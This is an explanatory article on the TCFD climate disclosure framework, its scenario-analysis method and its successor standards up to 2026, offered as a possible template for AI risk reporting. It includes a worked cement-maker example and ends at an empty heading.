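# The TCFD's Four Pillars and Scenario Analysis as a Template for AI Risk Reporting

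## What the TCFD was and what it asks companies to report

The Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) was a group of executives, investors and accountants who wrote a common format for company reports on climate risk. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities, set it up in December 2015, and it disbanded in October 2023. The format has four headings, known as the four pillars: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. These contain eleven recommended disclosures, one of which calls for scenario analysis, which means working out how an organisation would fare in several plausible futures without forecasting which will occur. The format now provides the structure for an international reporting standard and a model for reporting on nature, and several writers have proposed that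 AI companies report their risks in the same way.

### The problem of missing information

In April 2015 the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, a group of large economies, asked the FSB to review how the financial sector could take account of climate change. The FSB gathered officials and private firms that September. According to the TCFD's *Recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures* (2017), participants repeatedly raised the need for better information, and in December the FSB created a task force to address that need.

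The worry was that investors and lenders would misprice climate risk. A power company might plan to run its coal plants for another thirty years but have to close them in ten if governments tighten emissions rules. Investors who cannot see how much of the business depends on those plants will pay too much for its shares, and banks will lend to it at too low a rate. If the rules then change, or a rival technology becomes cheap, everyone corrects the mistake at once and prices fall suddenly. If banks, insurers and pension funds hold a lot of such assets, the fall can damage the financial system as well as the company's owners.

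Mark Carney, then chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, warned in *Remarks on the launch of the Recommendations of the Task Force* (2016) that without the necessary information markets would adjust in a way that was "incomplete, late and potentially destabilising". Disclosure could help even if investors disagreed about the climate. With good information, optimists and pessimists could each invest according to their views, and prices would move gradually as opinions changed.

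Carney said that, by some counts, around 400 climate disclosure schemes already existed, yet only about a third of the 1,000 largest US companies produced broadly comparable information on the financial risks. Many of the existing standards covered emissions and similar measures, and investors complained that they could not tell what the figures meant for the business.

The task force sorted climate risks into two groups. Transition risks come from the shift to a low-carbon economy and include carbon taxes, lawsuits, cheaper batteries and the loss of customers. Physical risks come from the climate itself, as single events such as floods or as slow changes such as rising seas. Both groups concern what climate change could do to the company's finances. The company's own effect on the climate is covered mainly by its emissions figures, on the reasoning that heavy emitters are likelier to face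 new taxes and limits. The focus is on finances because the intended readers were investors, lenders and insurers, not the general public.

Michael Bloomberg, founder of the financial data company Bloomberg LP, chaired the 32-member task force. Sixteen members came from finance, eight from other industries, and eight were other experts. They included people from the oil company Eni, the mining company BHP Billiton, Dow Chemical, BlackRock, JPMorgan Chase and Swiss Re, as well as the major accounting firms and credit rating agencies. The task force was meant to bring together people who write company reports and people who read them. Carney called the result a solution "for the market, by the market". No regulator, academic or campaign group was a member, although the task force hired a consultancy to advise on scenarios and had experts from CDP, Carbon Tracker and the London School of Economics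 oversee that work. When the draft came out in December 2016, every member organisation announced its support. The member organisations included companies worth about $1.5 trillion and financial institutions responsible for $20 trillion of assets.

### The eleven recommended disclosures

The TCFD's official list is short. An imaginary cement maker shows what each item involves.

| Pillar and item | What the company discloses | What the cement maker might write |
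|---|---|---|
| Governance (a) | The board's oversight of climate risks and opportunities | The audit committee hears a climate briefing twice a year and reviews it before approving any new kiln. |
| Governance (b) | Management's role in assessing and managing them | The chief operating officer answers for emissions and reports to that committee. |
| Strategy (a) | The risks and opportunities it sees over the short, medium and long term | Carbon prices may rise within five years; one riverside plant faces flooding after 2040; builders may want low-carbon cement. |
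| Strategy (b) | Their impact on its business, strategy and financial planning | The company has cancelled a coal-fired kiln and moved the money into research. |
| Strategy (c) | The resilience of its strategy under different scenarios, including one with warming of 2°C or less | In a 2°C scenario the two oldest plants lose money by 2035, and the company would close them. |
| Risk management (a) | How it identifies and assesses climate risks | Each plant manager scores flood, drought and carbon costs every year. |
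| Risk management (b) | How it manages them | The company insures the riverside plant and is raising its electrical equipment above flood level. |
| Risk management (c) | How these processes fit into its overall risk management | Climate scores go into the same risk register as fire and fraud. |
| Metrics and targets (a) | The metrics it uses to assess climate risks and opportunities | When weighing an investment, the company assumes a carbon price of $60 a tonne. |
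| Metrics and targets (b) | Its greenhouse gas emissions: Scope 1, Scope 2 and, if appropriate, Scope 3, with the related risks | Tonnes from its own kilns (Scope 1), from the electricity it buys (Scope 2), and from its suppliers and customers (Scope 3). |
| Metrics and targets (c) | Its targets, and its performance against them | The target is 25% less carbon per tonne of cement by 2030, from a 2015 base; the cut so far is 9%. |

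Five of the eleven items, the two on governance and the three on risk management, concern procedure, so a company can answer them at length without revealing how large its climate risk is. The other six concern the risk itself. Strategy (c), often called the resilience disclosure, is the hardest of these because the company has to say how its plans would fare in a future it may not expect or want. The task force included it because a company's present carbon footprint reveals little about how it would cope with a new tax or a new competitor. Carney called the item a "ground breaking innovation" in disclosure.

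The task force supplemented the list with extensive guidance. Some of it applies to every organisation, and the rest is for four kinds of financial firm (banks, insurers, asset owners and asset managers) and four industrial groups (energy; transportation; materials and buildings; and agriculture, food and forest products). The task force also set out seven principles, which say that disclosures should be relevant, specific, clear, consistent from year to year, comparable between companies, verifiable and timely. Comparability is the hardest of these to reconcile with the rest of the design, which leaves companies a lot of freedom.

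### The design choices of 2017

When the FSB proposed the task force, it specified that any recommendations would be voluntary, would respect the principle of materiality and would weigh costs against benefits. (Information is material if it is important enough to affect an investor's decision.) The FSB had little alternative to making them voluntary, since it cannot make law; its *Progress Report on Climate-Related Disclosures* (2023) carries a standing notice that its decisions are not binding. But the task force could rely on existing law. Most G20 countries require companies with public shares or debt to disclose material risks, including climate risks, in their financial reports. A company with a serious climate exposure therefore often had a legal duty to disclose it, even though using the task force's format was voluntary.

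The task force wanted the disclosures in the annual financial filing, which contains the audited accounts, and not in a separate sustainability brochure. It chose the filing partly because of the existing legal duty and partly because the chief financial officer and the audit committee would probably review anything that went into it. In some companies the climate specialists and the finance department barely spoke, and the TCFD hoped that working on a shared document would force them to. Where national rules did not allow an item in the filing, the company could put it in another official report, provided that it published the report at least once a year and checked it about as carefully.

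The TCFD recommends that every company report on governance and risk management, but on strategy and on metrics and targets only where the information is material. The task force argued that climate risk affects nearly every industry, so investors cannot avoid it by diversifying, and many therefore want to know how a company manages it even if the company thinks the sums involved are small. That argument is reasonable, but the five disclosures expected of every company all concern procedure, so a company that judges its climate risk immaterial can follow the recommendations without publishing a scenario or any numbers.

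The task force said that organisations in the four industrial groups with more than one billion US dollars in annual revenue should consider publishing the strategy and metrics items in another report even when they judge the information immaterial. About 2,250 of roughly 15,000 organisations exceed this threshold, and they account for over 90 percent of the Scope 1 and 2 emissions in their industries. The task force also expected these companies to do more rigorous scenario analysis and disclose more about the results.

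The task force recommended that a company use one scenario in which warming stays at or below 2°C, plus two or three others that suit its circumstances. The 2°C scenario is a common reference point because it roughly matches the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty in which nearly 200 governments agreed to hold warming well below that level. But the task force did not specify which 2°C scenario to use. Its members found the idea of standard scenarios "intuitively appealing" but rejected it as impractical at the time, because researchers had built most published scenarios to inform governments about the whole world, and companies in different industries could not apply them consistently. As a result, two steelmakers can each report that they would survive a 2°C scenario while assuming quite different carbon prices, which makes their reports hard for readers to compare.

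### What respondents objected to

The task force consulted twice. In April 2016 it asked about the scope of its work and heard from 203 participants in 24 countries. The draft recommendations of December 2016 drew responses from 320 organisations and individuals, with readers and writers of company reports in almost equal numbers. Most were supportive, but on several points companies wanted the recommendations to be more prescriptive than the task force was willing to make them.

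Scenario analysis was the main example. Respondents wanted the task force to name standard scenarios and define "short", "medium" and "long term". It declined to do either, reasoning on the definitions that a power station and a software product have very different lifetimes. It agreed that the work should be proportionate to a company's size, which led to the billion-dollar threshold for fuller scenario analysis, and it clarified what a resilience disclosure should contain. Some organisations feared lawsuits if they published views about such an uncertain future, but none of the changes the task force listed directly addresses that fear.

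Others disliked having to put information in a financial filing without first judging whether it was material. The task force still asked for this on governance and risk management, but let companies judge whether their information on strategy and on metrics and targets was material enough to include. Companies that already filled in several climate questionnaires complained about the burden of one more, and the task force gave them a guide showing how the existing schemes corresponded to the new items.

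Two changes went further. The draft had asked asset owners and managers to report the emissions associated with each million dollars, or other currency, that they invested. Investors objected that this measure depends on share prices. It assigns emissions according to the share of a company that the investor owns, so if the share price doubles, a million dollars buys half as large a stake and the reported footprint halves, even though the company emits as much as before. The task force replaced it with a weighted average of the carbon intensity of the companies in the portfolio, which avoids this problem, but conceded that even this was not necessarily a measure of risk. The second change concerned pay. The draft had asked only energy companies to consider describing how climate performance affects remuneration. Most commenters wanted this to apply more widely, and the final guidance covers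 any organisation for which climate issues are material.

Some asset owners, such as pension funds, objected to becoming the "policing body" for a voluntary scheme. The task force sympathised but still encouraged them to press companies to adopt its recommendations. The recommendations had no legal force, and the task force had few other ways to enforce them.

### From the task force to IFRS S2

The TCFD disbanded on 12 October 2023, the day it published its last status report. According to the FSB, 58 percent of the companies it reviewed by then reported on at least five of the eleven items, but only 4 percent reported on all of them. The IFRS Foundation, which is responsible for the international accounting standards, took over monitoring progress.

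The foundation's International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) had issued two standards that June. IFRS S1 covers sustainability reporting in general and IFRS S2 covers climate. Both use the TCFD's four pillars, and the IFRS Foundation (2023) said that companies applying the standards would automatically meet the TCFD recommendations. IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, endorsed the standards within a month and urged its 130 member jurisdictions to consider adopting them. Neither the ISSB nor IOSCO can compel companies to apply the standards, so they are binding only where a national authority adopts them.

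The IFRS Foundation's *Comparison IFRS S2 Climate-related Disclosures with the TCFD recommendations* (2023) shows that IFRS S2 keeps all eleven TCFD items, most of them in more detail. On resilience, a company must now also describe the main uncertainties it considered, its capacity to change its strategy over time, and how and when it carried out the scenario analysis. It must disclose any transition plan (a published plan for adapting the business to a low-carbon economy) and say whether it intends to rely on carbon credits to meet its emissions targets.

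IFRS S2 is looser than the TCFD's guidance in two respects. First, it does not specify a temperature for scenario analysis. A company chooses scenarios relevant to its circumstances and must state whether one of them is in line with the latest international climate agreement, but none has to be. Second, it requires information only if it is material, whereas by 2021 the TCFD's guidance encouraged companies to publish Scope 1 and 2 emissions whether or not they were material. A general allowance also lets companies use only the information they can obtain "without undue cost or effort".

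### Where the format is law in late 2026

The format's content has spread widely, but over the past year several governments have retreated from making it compulsory. S&P Global's *Where does the world stand on ISSB adoption?* (2026) counted 35 jurisdictions that had adopted the ISSB standards by 22 July 2026, with 11 more planning to. That total includes both voluntary and mandatory regimes, so it is a better measure of how widely the format has spread than of how often it is compulsory.

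Britain illustrates the difference. Its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) wrote the TCFD recommendations into its listing rules for financial years starting in 2021, on a "comply or explain" basis, which means a company either makes the disclosures or says why it has not. In January 2026 the FCA proposed to make a British version of IFRS S2 mandatory. *UK regulator abandons mandatory climate disclosures for listed companies* (Seers, 2026) reports that the FCA dropped that plan on 30 September, after respondents questioned whether a mandate would be proportionate and good for competitiveness. Under the final rules, set out in the FCA's *PS26/19* (2026), listed companies must still comply or explain, but they move from the TCFD items to the newer standard for accounting periods beginning on or after 1 January 2027. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, company law separately requires some UK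 companies to publish climate-related financial information. The FCA had found that 92 percent of the large companies it reviewed complied with the TCFD in their 2025 annual reports, so the immediate effect on what investors see may be small.

The European Union has its own standards, which, unlike the ISSB's, require companies to report how they affect the environment and society as well as how environmental and social issues affect their finances. This approach is known as double materiality. Amendments that took effect on 18 March 2026 greatly reduced the number of companies that have to report.

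No federal climate disclosure rule has ever operated in the United States. The Securities and Exchange Commission adopted one in March 2024, but lawsuits held it up, and in 2025 the commission, under new leadership, stopped defending it in court. In May 2026 it proposed rescinding the rule as too costly and beyond its legal authority. California passed two laws in 2023. One requires large companies to report emissions. According to S&P Global, Scope 1 and 2 reports are due from 10 November 2026 and Scope 3 reports from 2027. The other law is closer to the TCFD because it calls for a report on climate-related financial risk every two years. The first of these reports were due by 1 January 2026, but a court injunction put the law on hold, and as of August companies could publish them voluntarily.

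Elsewhere, countries have both tightened and loosened reporting requirements. Australia's climate standard builds on IFRS S2, and Japan's standard setter issued domestic standards modelled on the ISSB's in March 2025. South Korea has decided to lower the asset threshold for its planned requirement from 30 trillion won to 10 trillion, so the rule will cover more listed companies when it starts in 2028. New Zealand has had its own climate reporting rules since 2023 and proposes to replace them with a version of IFRS S2, which would not become mandatory until 2033. Brazil made ISSB reporting compulsory from January 2026, but replaced the obligation with comply or explain in June, before the first reports were due.

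### Terms from AI reporting

AI companies already publish documents about risk. A *frontier developer* is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its *safety framework* is its published policy for assessing and managing severe risks from those models. A *system card* accompanies a particular model and reports its tests, risks and safeguards. A *risk report* is published periodically and assesses the overall risk from the developer's models, given its safeguards.

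## How scenario analysis works, in narrative and in numbers

A company preparing a resilience disclosure starts by describing several possible futures, called scenarios. Each consists of a future state, such as a world in 2040 with a high carbon price, and a plausible path from today to that state. The company then works out what would happen to its sales, costs and assets in each scenario. If its strategy does badly in one of them, the company can change the strategy or prepare a fallback.

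The oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought scenario analysis into business planning in the early 1970s. A few oil and mining companies, among them ConocoPhillips and BHP Billiton, were already applying it to climate change by 2017, when the TCFD issued a technical supplement on the method, *The Use of Scenario Analysis in Disclosure of Climate-Related Risks and Opportunities*.

### Forecasts, sensitivity analysis and stress tests

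Several other techniques deal with the future, and companies sometimes confuse them in their reports. For a cement maker that has to pay for the carbon it emits, a forecaster would use past prices and current trends to estimate the single most probable carbon price for 2035, perhaps $60 a tonne. A plan based on that price works well if the forecast is right, but the company learns little about what happens if it is wrong.

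In a sensitivity analysis, the company changes one assumption, holds the others fixed, and recalculates. It might find that each extra $10 on the carbon price costs it $8 million a year. This is useful, but a government that tripled the carbon price would probably also rewrite its building codes and subsidise low-carbon cement. In a scenario analysis, the company has to change all of these together and explain how they fit.

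Banks also use value at risk, which gives the size of loss a portfolio might suffer over a set period at a particular probability. Unlike scenario analysis, this calculation requires probabilities.

Stress tests are closer to scenario analysis. In a stress test, a company imagines a bad event and checks whether it has enough capital, earnings or cash to survive. UK government guidance for pension schemes, *Scenario analysis*, suggests stress testing to study a sudden shock, such as a government abruptly bringing forward its climate targets. In a reverse stress test, the company assumes it has failed and looks for circumstances that would cause this, such as the carbon price at which the cement maker's earnings would disappear. The TCFD treats both as special kinds of scenario. They differ from a full scenario analysis mainly because a stress test covers only bad outcomes and usually ends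 in a pass or a fail, while a full analysis includes favourable futures and should end in decisions about strategy.

Scenarios can be *normative* or *exploratory*. In a normative scenario, the company picks a future it wants, such as net zero emissions in 2050, and works backwards to find out how to get there. Exploratory scenarios cover a range of futures, including ones the company doesn't want. Normative scenarios are good for setting targets, but the resilience disclosure calls for exploratory ones, because a company that publishes only its route to net zero hasn't tested that plan against other futures.

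### The procedure

The TCFD laid out six steps for scenario analysis in 2017. After interviewing companies about their experience, it added detail in its *Guidance on Scenario Analysis for Non-Financial Companies* (2020).

The company first assigns a board committee to oversee the work, a senior executive to sponsor it, and a small team to do it. The TCFD estimated that a typical exercise takes a handful of full-time staff three to nine months. It also advised the board or chief executive to state the company's view of climate change at the start, so that staff would not spend the workshops arguing about politics.

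The second step is to find out where the company is exposed and turn that into a question narrow enough to answer. For example, "How might carbon prices affect our two oldest kilns before 2040, and what should we do about it?" concerns particular facts and a particular decision, while "How will climate change affect us?" is too broad.

Third, the team builds the scenarios. It lists the outside forces relevant to the question (social, technological, economic, environmental and political) and concentrates on those that are both important and uncertain. People tend to label one scenario good and the other bad when there are only two, and when there are three, they tend to treat the middle one as the forecast and the others as high and low versions of it. The TCFD suggested three or four scenarios for a company with some experience, each with a different combination of forces. Every scenario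 should be plausible and internally consistent, and should challenge what managers already believe.

A scenario's effect on a company depends on how quickly policy changes as well as on how much the planet warms. Governments could hold warming to 2°C by raising carbon prices gradually from now on, or by doing little for ten years and then raising them steeply. The TCFD calls the first path "orderly" and the second "disorderly". A cement maker due to replace its kilns in 2032 might cope easily with the first but be ruined by the second.

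In the fourth step, the company estimates how each scenario would affect its costs, revenues, supply chain and assets. In the fifth, it chooses responses. The TCFD advised companies to look first for actions that help in several scenarios, including "low regrets" options, which also carry little risk. It also recommended choosing *signposts*, which are measurable developments, such as a new carbon tax or a fall in battery prices, that indicate which scenario the world is moving towards. If the cement maker postpones rebuilding a kiln, it can use signposts to decide when to revisit that decision.

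The last step is to document the work and publish the important parts. In its main 2017 report, the TCFD said that companies with significant exposure should consider disclosing four things:

- the scenarios they used, including the one at 2°C or lower
- the critical inputs, assumptions and analytical choices, with rough sensitivities to the main assumptions
- the time frames, with short-, medium- and long-term milestones
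- the resilience of the strategy, including how it would perform in each scenario and any material effect on the company's finances.

The second item lets a reader check the fourth. The TCFD listed many questions under it in the supplement. On carbon prices alone, it asked how the price would change over time, which regions and industries would pay it, and whether it would apply to all emissions or only at the margin. Two companies that both use a $100 carbon price might differ on any of these points.

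### Stories, numbers and deep uncertainty

A casino faces uncertainty with known odds, and an insurer that covers house fires can estimate its odds from decades of claims. Under *deep uncertainty*, experts cannot agree on the probabilities of outcomes or on how to model them. *Scenario analysis of transition risk in finance* (2022), by the French climate economics institute I4CE, applies the term to the shift to a low-carbon economy because the changes would be complex and unprecedented. There is no record of past decarbonisations from which to estimate the odds, and I4CE concluded that conventional financial risk methods do not suit the problem.

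Scenario planners in the Shell tradition use stories. A narrative can include changes that don't fit in a company's spreadsheet, such as architects switching from concrete to timber, or a neighbouring country taxing imported cement. It also reaches managers who would ignore a model. In an account written for the TCFD's 2020 guidance, the property company Lendlease described making short films of four futures with different levels of warming and showing them in workshops to more than 200 senior leaders. It said the workshops led to immediate action and helped shape new targets. Because Lendlease was assessing its own project, its account is reasonable evidence that stories get executives to pay attention but weak evidence that they improve decisions.

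Adding detail to a story makes it more convincing but less likely to come true. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group gave the higher probability, even though the second event can't be more likely than the first because every case of it is also a case of the first. A vivid scenario can mislead a board in the same way, even if nobody mentions probabilities. A company can also write a story in which it does well without stating how well, or at what carbon price.

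To calculate a scenario's effect on earnings, a cement maker has to commit to a carbon price, a volume of emissions and a guess about its customers, and others can then challenge each of these. Calculation also identifies thresholds. A company that knows a new kiln pays for itself at carbon prices above $100 a tonne needs only a view on whether prices will go above that level, which is easier to discuss than the exact probability of every price.

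Robust decision making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, takes this furthest. Analysts run a proposed strategy through a computer model with thousands of combinations of assumptions, rather than writing three or four scenarios at the outset. They then search the results for the conditions in which the strategy fails, and those conditions become the scenarios to discuss. The aim is a strategy that does acceptably well across many futures, even if it is not the best in any of them. The TCFD took a related idea from *When we don't know the costs or the benefits*, a 1996 paper by Lempert, Michael Schlesinger and Steven Bankes, and advised companies to prefer adaptive strategies, which they can correct as they learn more about the climate and the economy.

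Numerical results look more certain than they are. A model covers only the relationships its builders thought of, so running it ten thousand times will not reveal a timber boom they left out. The TCFD cautioned companies against rushing to quantify, because they could pay consultants for an elaborate model before thinking through the narrative. But it also called quantification a necessary goal for a mature process, since investors expect it.

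The TCFD advises companies to use both narrative and numbers, starting with narrative. British companies seem to have worked in roughly that order. *Scenario Analysis in Corporate Reporting* (Charnock, 2021), a study for the UK's accounting regulator, draws on interviews with 44 people at 16 companies. In the sequence it describes, a company selects scenarios and writes narratives in its first round, then puts money figures on the main risks in its second. Interviewees said the first attempt mostly taught them how to do the exercise.

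The order is sensible because the two methods catch different mistakes. Writing the story can reveal that the model lacks an important variable, and doing the arithmetic can reveal that an optimistic story depends on an implausible number. The numbers matter more to an outside reader, who did not benefit from the workshop discussion and sees only what the company decides to write down.

### Reference scenarios

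Few companies can model the world's energy system, so most use scenarios published by organizations that can. A reference scenario is a published scenario that many companies use, so that their results can be compared. (The TCFD's 2020 guidance also uses the term to mean a business-as-usual baseline.) The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes scenarios for energy supply and demand. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, publishes scenarios meant for testing banks and insurers. For physical risks, companies often use the emissions pathways in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body.

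These scenarios supply figures that a cement maker could not sensibly make up for itself. In its 2021 net zero scenario, for example, the IEA assumed that industry in advanced economies would pay $130 for a tonne of carbon dioxide in 2030 and $250 in 2050, while the poorest group of countries would pay $15 and $55. A company that adopts these prices saves a lot of work and is harder to accuse of choosing a convenient number. The NGFS added scenarios in which governments delay and then act abruptly, a possibility that many earlier global scenarios left out.

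A common complaint is that global scenarios are too coarse for a company that wants to know about cement demand in one region. This is part of the reason the task force named no standard scenario in 2017. Charnock reported that linking global scenarios to effects on a particular business was a key challenge, and that utilities and financial firms managed it best because they had scenarios made for their own industries.

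Scenarios that reach the same temperature can also differ in much else. The TCFD reproduced a chart, based on 408 scenarios, in which emissions follow widely different paths to the same 2°C. Many of the most ambitious paths rely on removing large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air later in the century. If that technology removes less than expected, governments aiming for the same temperature would have to cut emissions faster, and the cement maker would face higher carbon costs than those in the scenario.

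People also mistake reference scenarios for forecasts. During the 2010s the IEA's central scenario repeatedly showed solar power growing much more slowly than it did. The IEA replied, fairly, that the scenario reflected existing policies and was never a prediction, but a company that had planned around it would still have underestimated its competitors. The label "business as usual" leads people to treat a high-warming scenario as the expected outcome. In an example in the 2020 guidance, the drug maker Novo Nordisk gave that name to an IPCC pathway with 3.2 to 4.5°C of warming by 2100, although the same guidance put warming under governments' existing commitments at 2.7 to 3.5°C.

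A more general worry is that the scenarios understate the danger. Most assume fairly smooth change, so they leave out tipping points in the climate and panics in markets. But scenarios can also overstate the danger, and an error in a shared scenario affects every bank that uses it. In November 2024 the NGFS sharply raised its estimates of physical damage, based on a paper in *Nature* by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz. Other researchers then found that anomalous data for Uzbekistan alone had greatly inflated the paper's estimate of losses by 2100, and the authors retracted it in December 2025.

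A sensible compromise is for each company to run at least one reference scenario unaltered, for comparison, and to write others around its own weak points. The TCFD noted that investors tend to trust companies' own scenarios less, so these need fuller explanation.

### What the rules require

Regulators have taken different views on how much of this to prescribe.

| Rule | Scenarios the company must analyse |
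|---|---|
| TCFD recommendations (2017) | One at 2°C or lower, plus others that suit the company |
| IFRS S2 (2023) | No set number and no set temperature |
| New Zealand's Climate Standard 1 (2022) | At least three: one at 1.5°C, one at 3°C or more, and a third |
| Australia's Corporations Act (as amended in 2024) | At least two: one at 1.5°C, and one well above 2°C, which the government has explained as 2.5°C or more |

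The ISSB instead focused on having companies explain their analysis. Paragraph 22 of IFRS S2, reprinted in the ISSB's *Supplement to AP3A* (2026), separates a company's assessment of its resilience from its account of how it did the analysis. In that account, the company names the scenarios and their sources, says whether they were diverse, gives the time horizons and the parts of the business the analysis covered, and sets out its key assumptions about policy, the wider economy, regional conditions, energy and technology.

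A proportionality test determines how thorough the analysis must be. The company must consider all "reasonable and supportable" information it can get without undue cost or effort, and weigh its exposure to climate risk against its skills and resources. A company with high exposure and enough skills and resources must use more advanced quantitative analysis, but one with high exposure and little expertise may start with narratives and move to more advanced analysis over time. According to the IFRS Foundation's *Climate resilience and climate-related scenario analysis requirements in IFRS S2* (2026), the company must reassess its resilience every year but can leave the scenario analysis itself until its next strategic planning cycle, which under the standard might be three to five years long.

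The ISSB's first draft let a company use another method if it was "unable" to do scenario analysis. In November 2022, as the ISSB's *Using scenario analysis to assess climate resilience* records, the board decided to require scenario analysis of every company and to vary only how demanding the analysis must be. It also counts free scenarios from authoritative sources as available without undue cost, so a company cannot easily claim that the analysis is too expensive.

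The standard is much weaker on results. In explaining the rule, the ISSB emphasised that a company does not have to disclose the results of its scenario analysis, only its interpretation of them. A cement maker could calculate its earnings in three scenarios, withhold the figures, and report that it considers its strategy resilient.

New Zealand and Australia fix the temperatures in companies' scenarios, which prevents a company from choosing only mild futures. Pairing a low temperature with a high one makes sense because companies generally face the greatest transition risk in a world that cuts emissions quickly and the greatest physical risk in a world that does not. A company can learn from the 1.5°C scenario even if it doubts that 1.5°C is still achievable, just as a bank can learn from imagining a severe recession. However, neither country fixes the carbon price that goes with each temperature,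 and for a cement maker the carbon price may matter more than the temperature does.

### A cement maker's choice

An invented example shows how much can depend on one assumption. A cement maker earns $200 million a year before carbon costs and emits 2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. It considers three scenarios, in which carbon costs $30, $100 or $200 a tonne, and assumes it can pass 60 percent of its carbon bill on to customers. It can either do nothing or spend $40 million a year to halve its emissions. For simplicity, the example assumes that the company sells the same amount of cement in every case and cannot pass on the $40 million.

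At $100 a tonne, the company's carbon bill is $200 million if it does nothing. Customers cover $120 million, the company pays the other $80 million, and its earnings fall to $120 million. If it halves its emissions, the bill is $100 million and the company's share is $40 million. It also pays $40 million for the equipment, so its earnings are again $120 million.

The company can compare the two options without probabilities by calculating *regret*, which is how much less it earns with the option it chose than it would have earned with the better option at a given carbon price.

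| Carbon price per tonne | Earnings if it does nothing | Earnings if it halves emissions | Regret from doing nothing | Regret from halving emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $176m | $148m | $0 | $28m |
| $100 | $120m | $120m | $0 | $0 |
| $200 | $40m | $80m | $40m | $0 |

Doing nothing could cost the company as much as $40 million a year compared with the better choice, while halving emissions could cost it at most $28 million. A cautious board might therefore halve emissions, following a rule of thumb that decision theorists call *minimax regret*. Halving emissions is also better in the worst case, where the company would earn $80 million instead of $40 million.

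One weakness of the rule is that its answer depends on which scenarios are in the table. If the company had left out the $200 scenario, doing nothing would never have caused any regret. Probabilities also still matter. On average, halving emissions earns more only if the $200 price is at least 0.7 times as likely as the $30 price, so a board that is confident of low prices could reasonably do nothing. It could also wait and install the equipment once the price passes $100, if it can do so quickly.

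Now suppose that the company can pass on 80 percent of its carbon bill instead of 60.

| Carbon price per tonne | Earnings if it does nothing | Earnings if it halves emissions | Regret from doing nothing | Regret from halving emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $188m | $154m | $0 | $34m |
| $100 | $160m | $140m | $0 | $20m |
| $200 | $120m | $120m | $0 | $0 |

Halving emissions never comes out ahead, though it ties at $200. Only the guess about customers has changed; the scenarios and the equipment are the same as before.

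The reason is that customers now receive most of the benefit of the lower carbon bill. If *s* is the share of the bill that the company passes on, halving emissions costs $40 million and saves the company (1 − *s*) times the carbon price on each of a million tonnes. Halving emissions therefore breaks even at a carbon price of $40 ÷ (1 − *s*), or $100 when *s* is 60 percent and $200 when *s* is 80 percent. Under minimax regret, the decision changes when *s* is about 65 percent, only five points above the company's original assumption, and few companies could estimate their customers' behaviour that precisely ten years ahead.

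Besides the percentage, an investor would need to know whether the company thinks its prices depend on its own carbon costs or on its competitors' costs. The calculation assumes that when the company's carbon bill falls, its prices fall too. But if competitors' costs set the market price, the company can charge the same whether or not it cuts its emissions. It then keeps the whole saving, so halving emissions pays at any carbon price above $40, whatever share of the cost customers bear.

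Suppose the company reports only that it tested its strategy at carbon prices of $30, $100 and $200 a tonne and found it resilient. The reader still cannot tell whether the company should rebuild its kilns or leave them alone. IFRS S2 does not list the share of costs passed to customers among its named assumptions. The ISSB says that the list is not exhaustive and that companies should disclose other material assumptions. This one is plainly material, but the company makes that judgement itself.

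It may also have a commercial reason for silence, since disclosure would show customers how large a price rise it expects them to accept. In a 2019 TCFD survey, 46 percent of 180 companies said that confidential business information made it difficult to disclose their scenario assumptions. The TCFD told companies to err on the side of disclosure. A company that will not publish its exact assumption could still give earnings for a range, such as 50 to 80 percent, or state the carbon price above which halving emissions would be profitable.

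## What reviews of climate reports found about scenario disclosures

Most companies that report on climate leave out the resilience disclosure, which describes how their strategy would hold up under different scenarios. In the TCFD's final review of company reports, only 11 percent of companies included it, while 71 percent published the metrics they used to assess climate risk and 66 percent published climate targets. In a larger review a year later, the share that included the resilience disclosure was also 11 percent. Studies of the wording of climate reports have also found many vague promises.

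### The TCFD's count

The TCFD's *2023 Status Report* covers 1,365 public companies in eight industries over fiscal years 2020 to 2022. Most are large, because the TCFD limited its original sample to banks and insurers above minimum asset levels and non-financial companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. The companies had published more than 19,000 reports, which would have taken people thousands of hours to read, so the TCFD used a language model to review them.

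Staff at Bloomberg LP trained the model on passages that human annotators had matched to the eleven recommended disclosures. Software first searched the reports for relevant keywords, and the model then classified the passages that the search found. A company earned credit for a disclosure if any of its reports for the year contained at least one matching passage, so a cement maker with one suitable paragraph in a long annual report would count the same as a competitor that published a detailed study of four scenarios.

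Companies made rapid progress by this measure. The average company made 3.2 of the eleven disclosures for 2020 and 5.3 for 2022, and the share making at least five rose from 18 to 58 percent. The share making the resilience disclosure rose from 4 percent in 2020 to 9 percent in 2021 and 11 percent in 2022. This disclosure was the least common of the eleven in all three years, which helps explain why only 4 percent of companies made them all.

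Companies were much readier to set a target than to test a strategy, even in Europe, where they disclosed the most.

| Region | Companies | Disclosed climate targets, 2022 | Disclosed resilience, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 324 | 92% | 24% |
| Asia Pacific | 279 | 57% | 11% |
| North America | 659 | 60% | 6% |
| Middle East and Africa | 65 | 48% | 6% |
| Latin America | 38 | 42% | 3% |

Larger companies were also more likely to make the resilience disclosure. Sixteen percent of those with a stock market value above $12.3 billion did so, compared with 5 percent of those worth less than $3.2 billion. Among industries, agriculture, food and forest products had the highest rate at 17 percent, followed by energy at 16 percent. The rate in transportation was only 6 percent, although the group includes carmakers and airlines, whose business depends heavily on future fuel rules.

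For fiscal year 2022, the TCFD also ran the model on a wider sample of about 3,100 companies, many of them smaller. The regional results combined imply that about 6 percent of these companies disclosed the resilience of their strategies. In every region except Europe, at least one industry had no companies that made this disclosure.

### How accurate the count is

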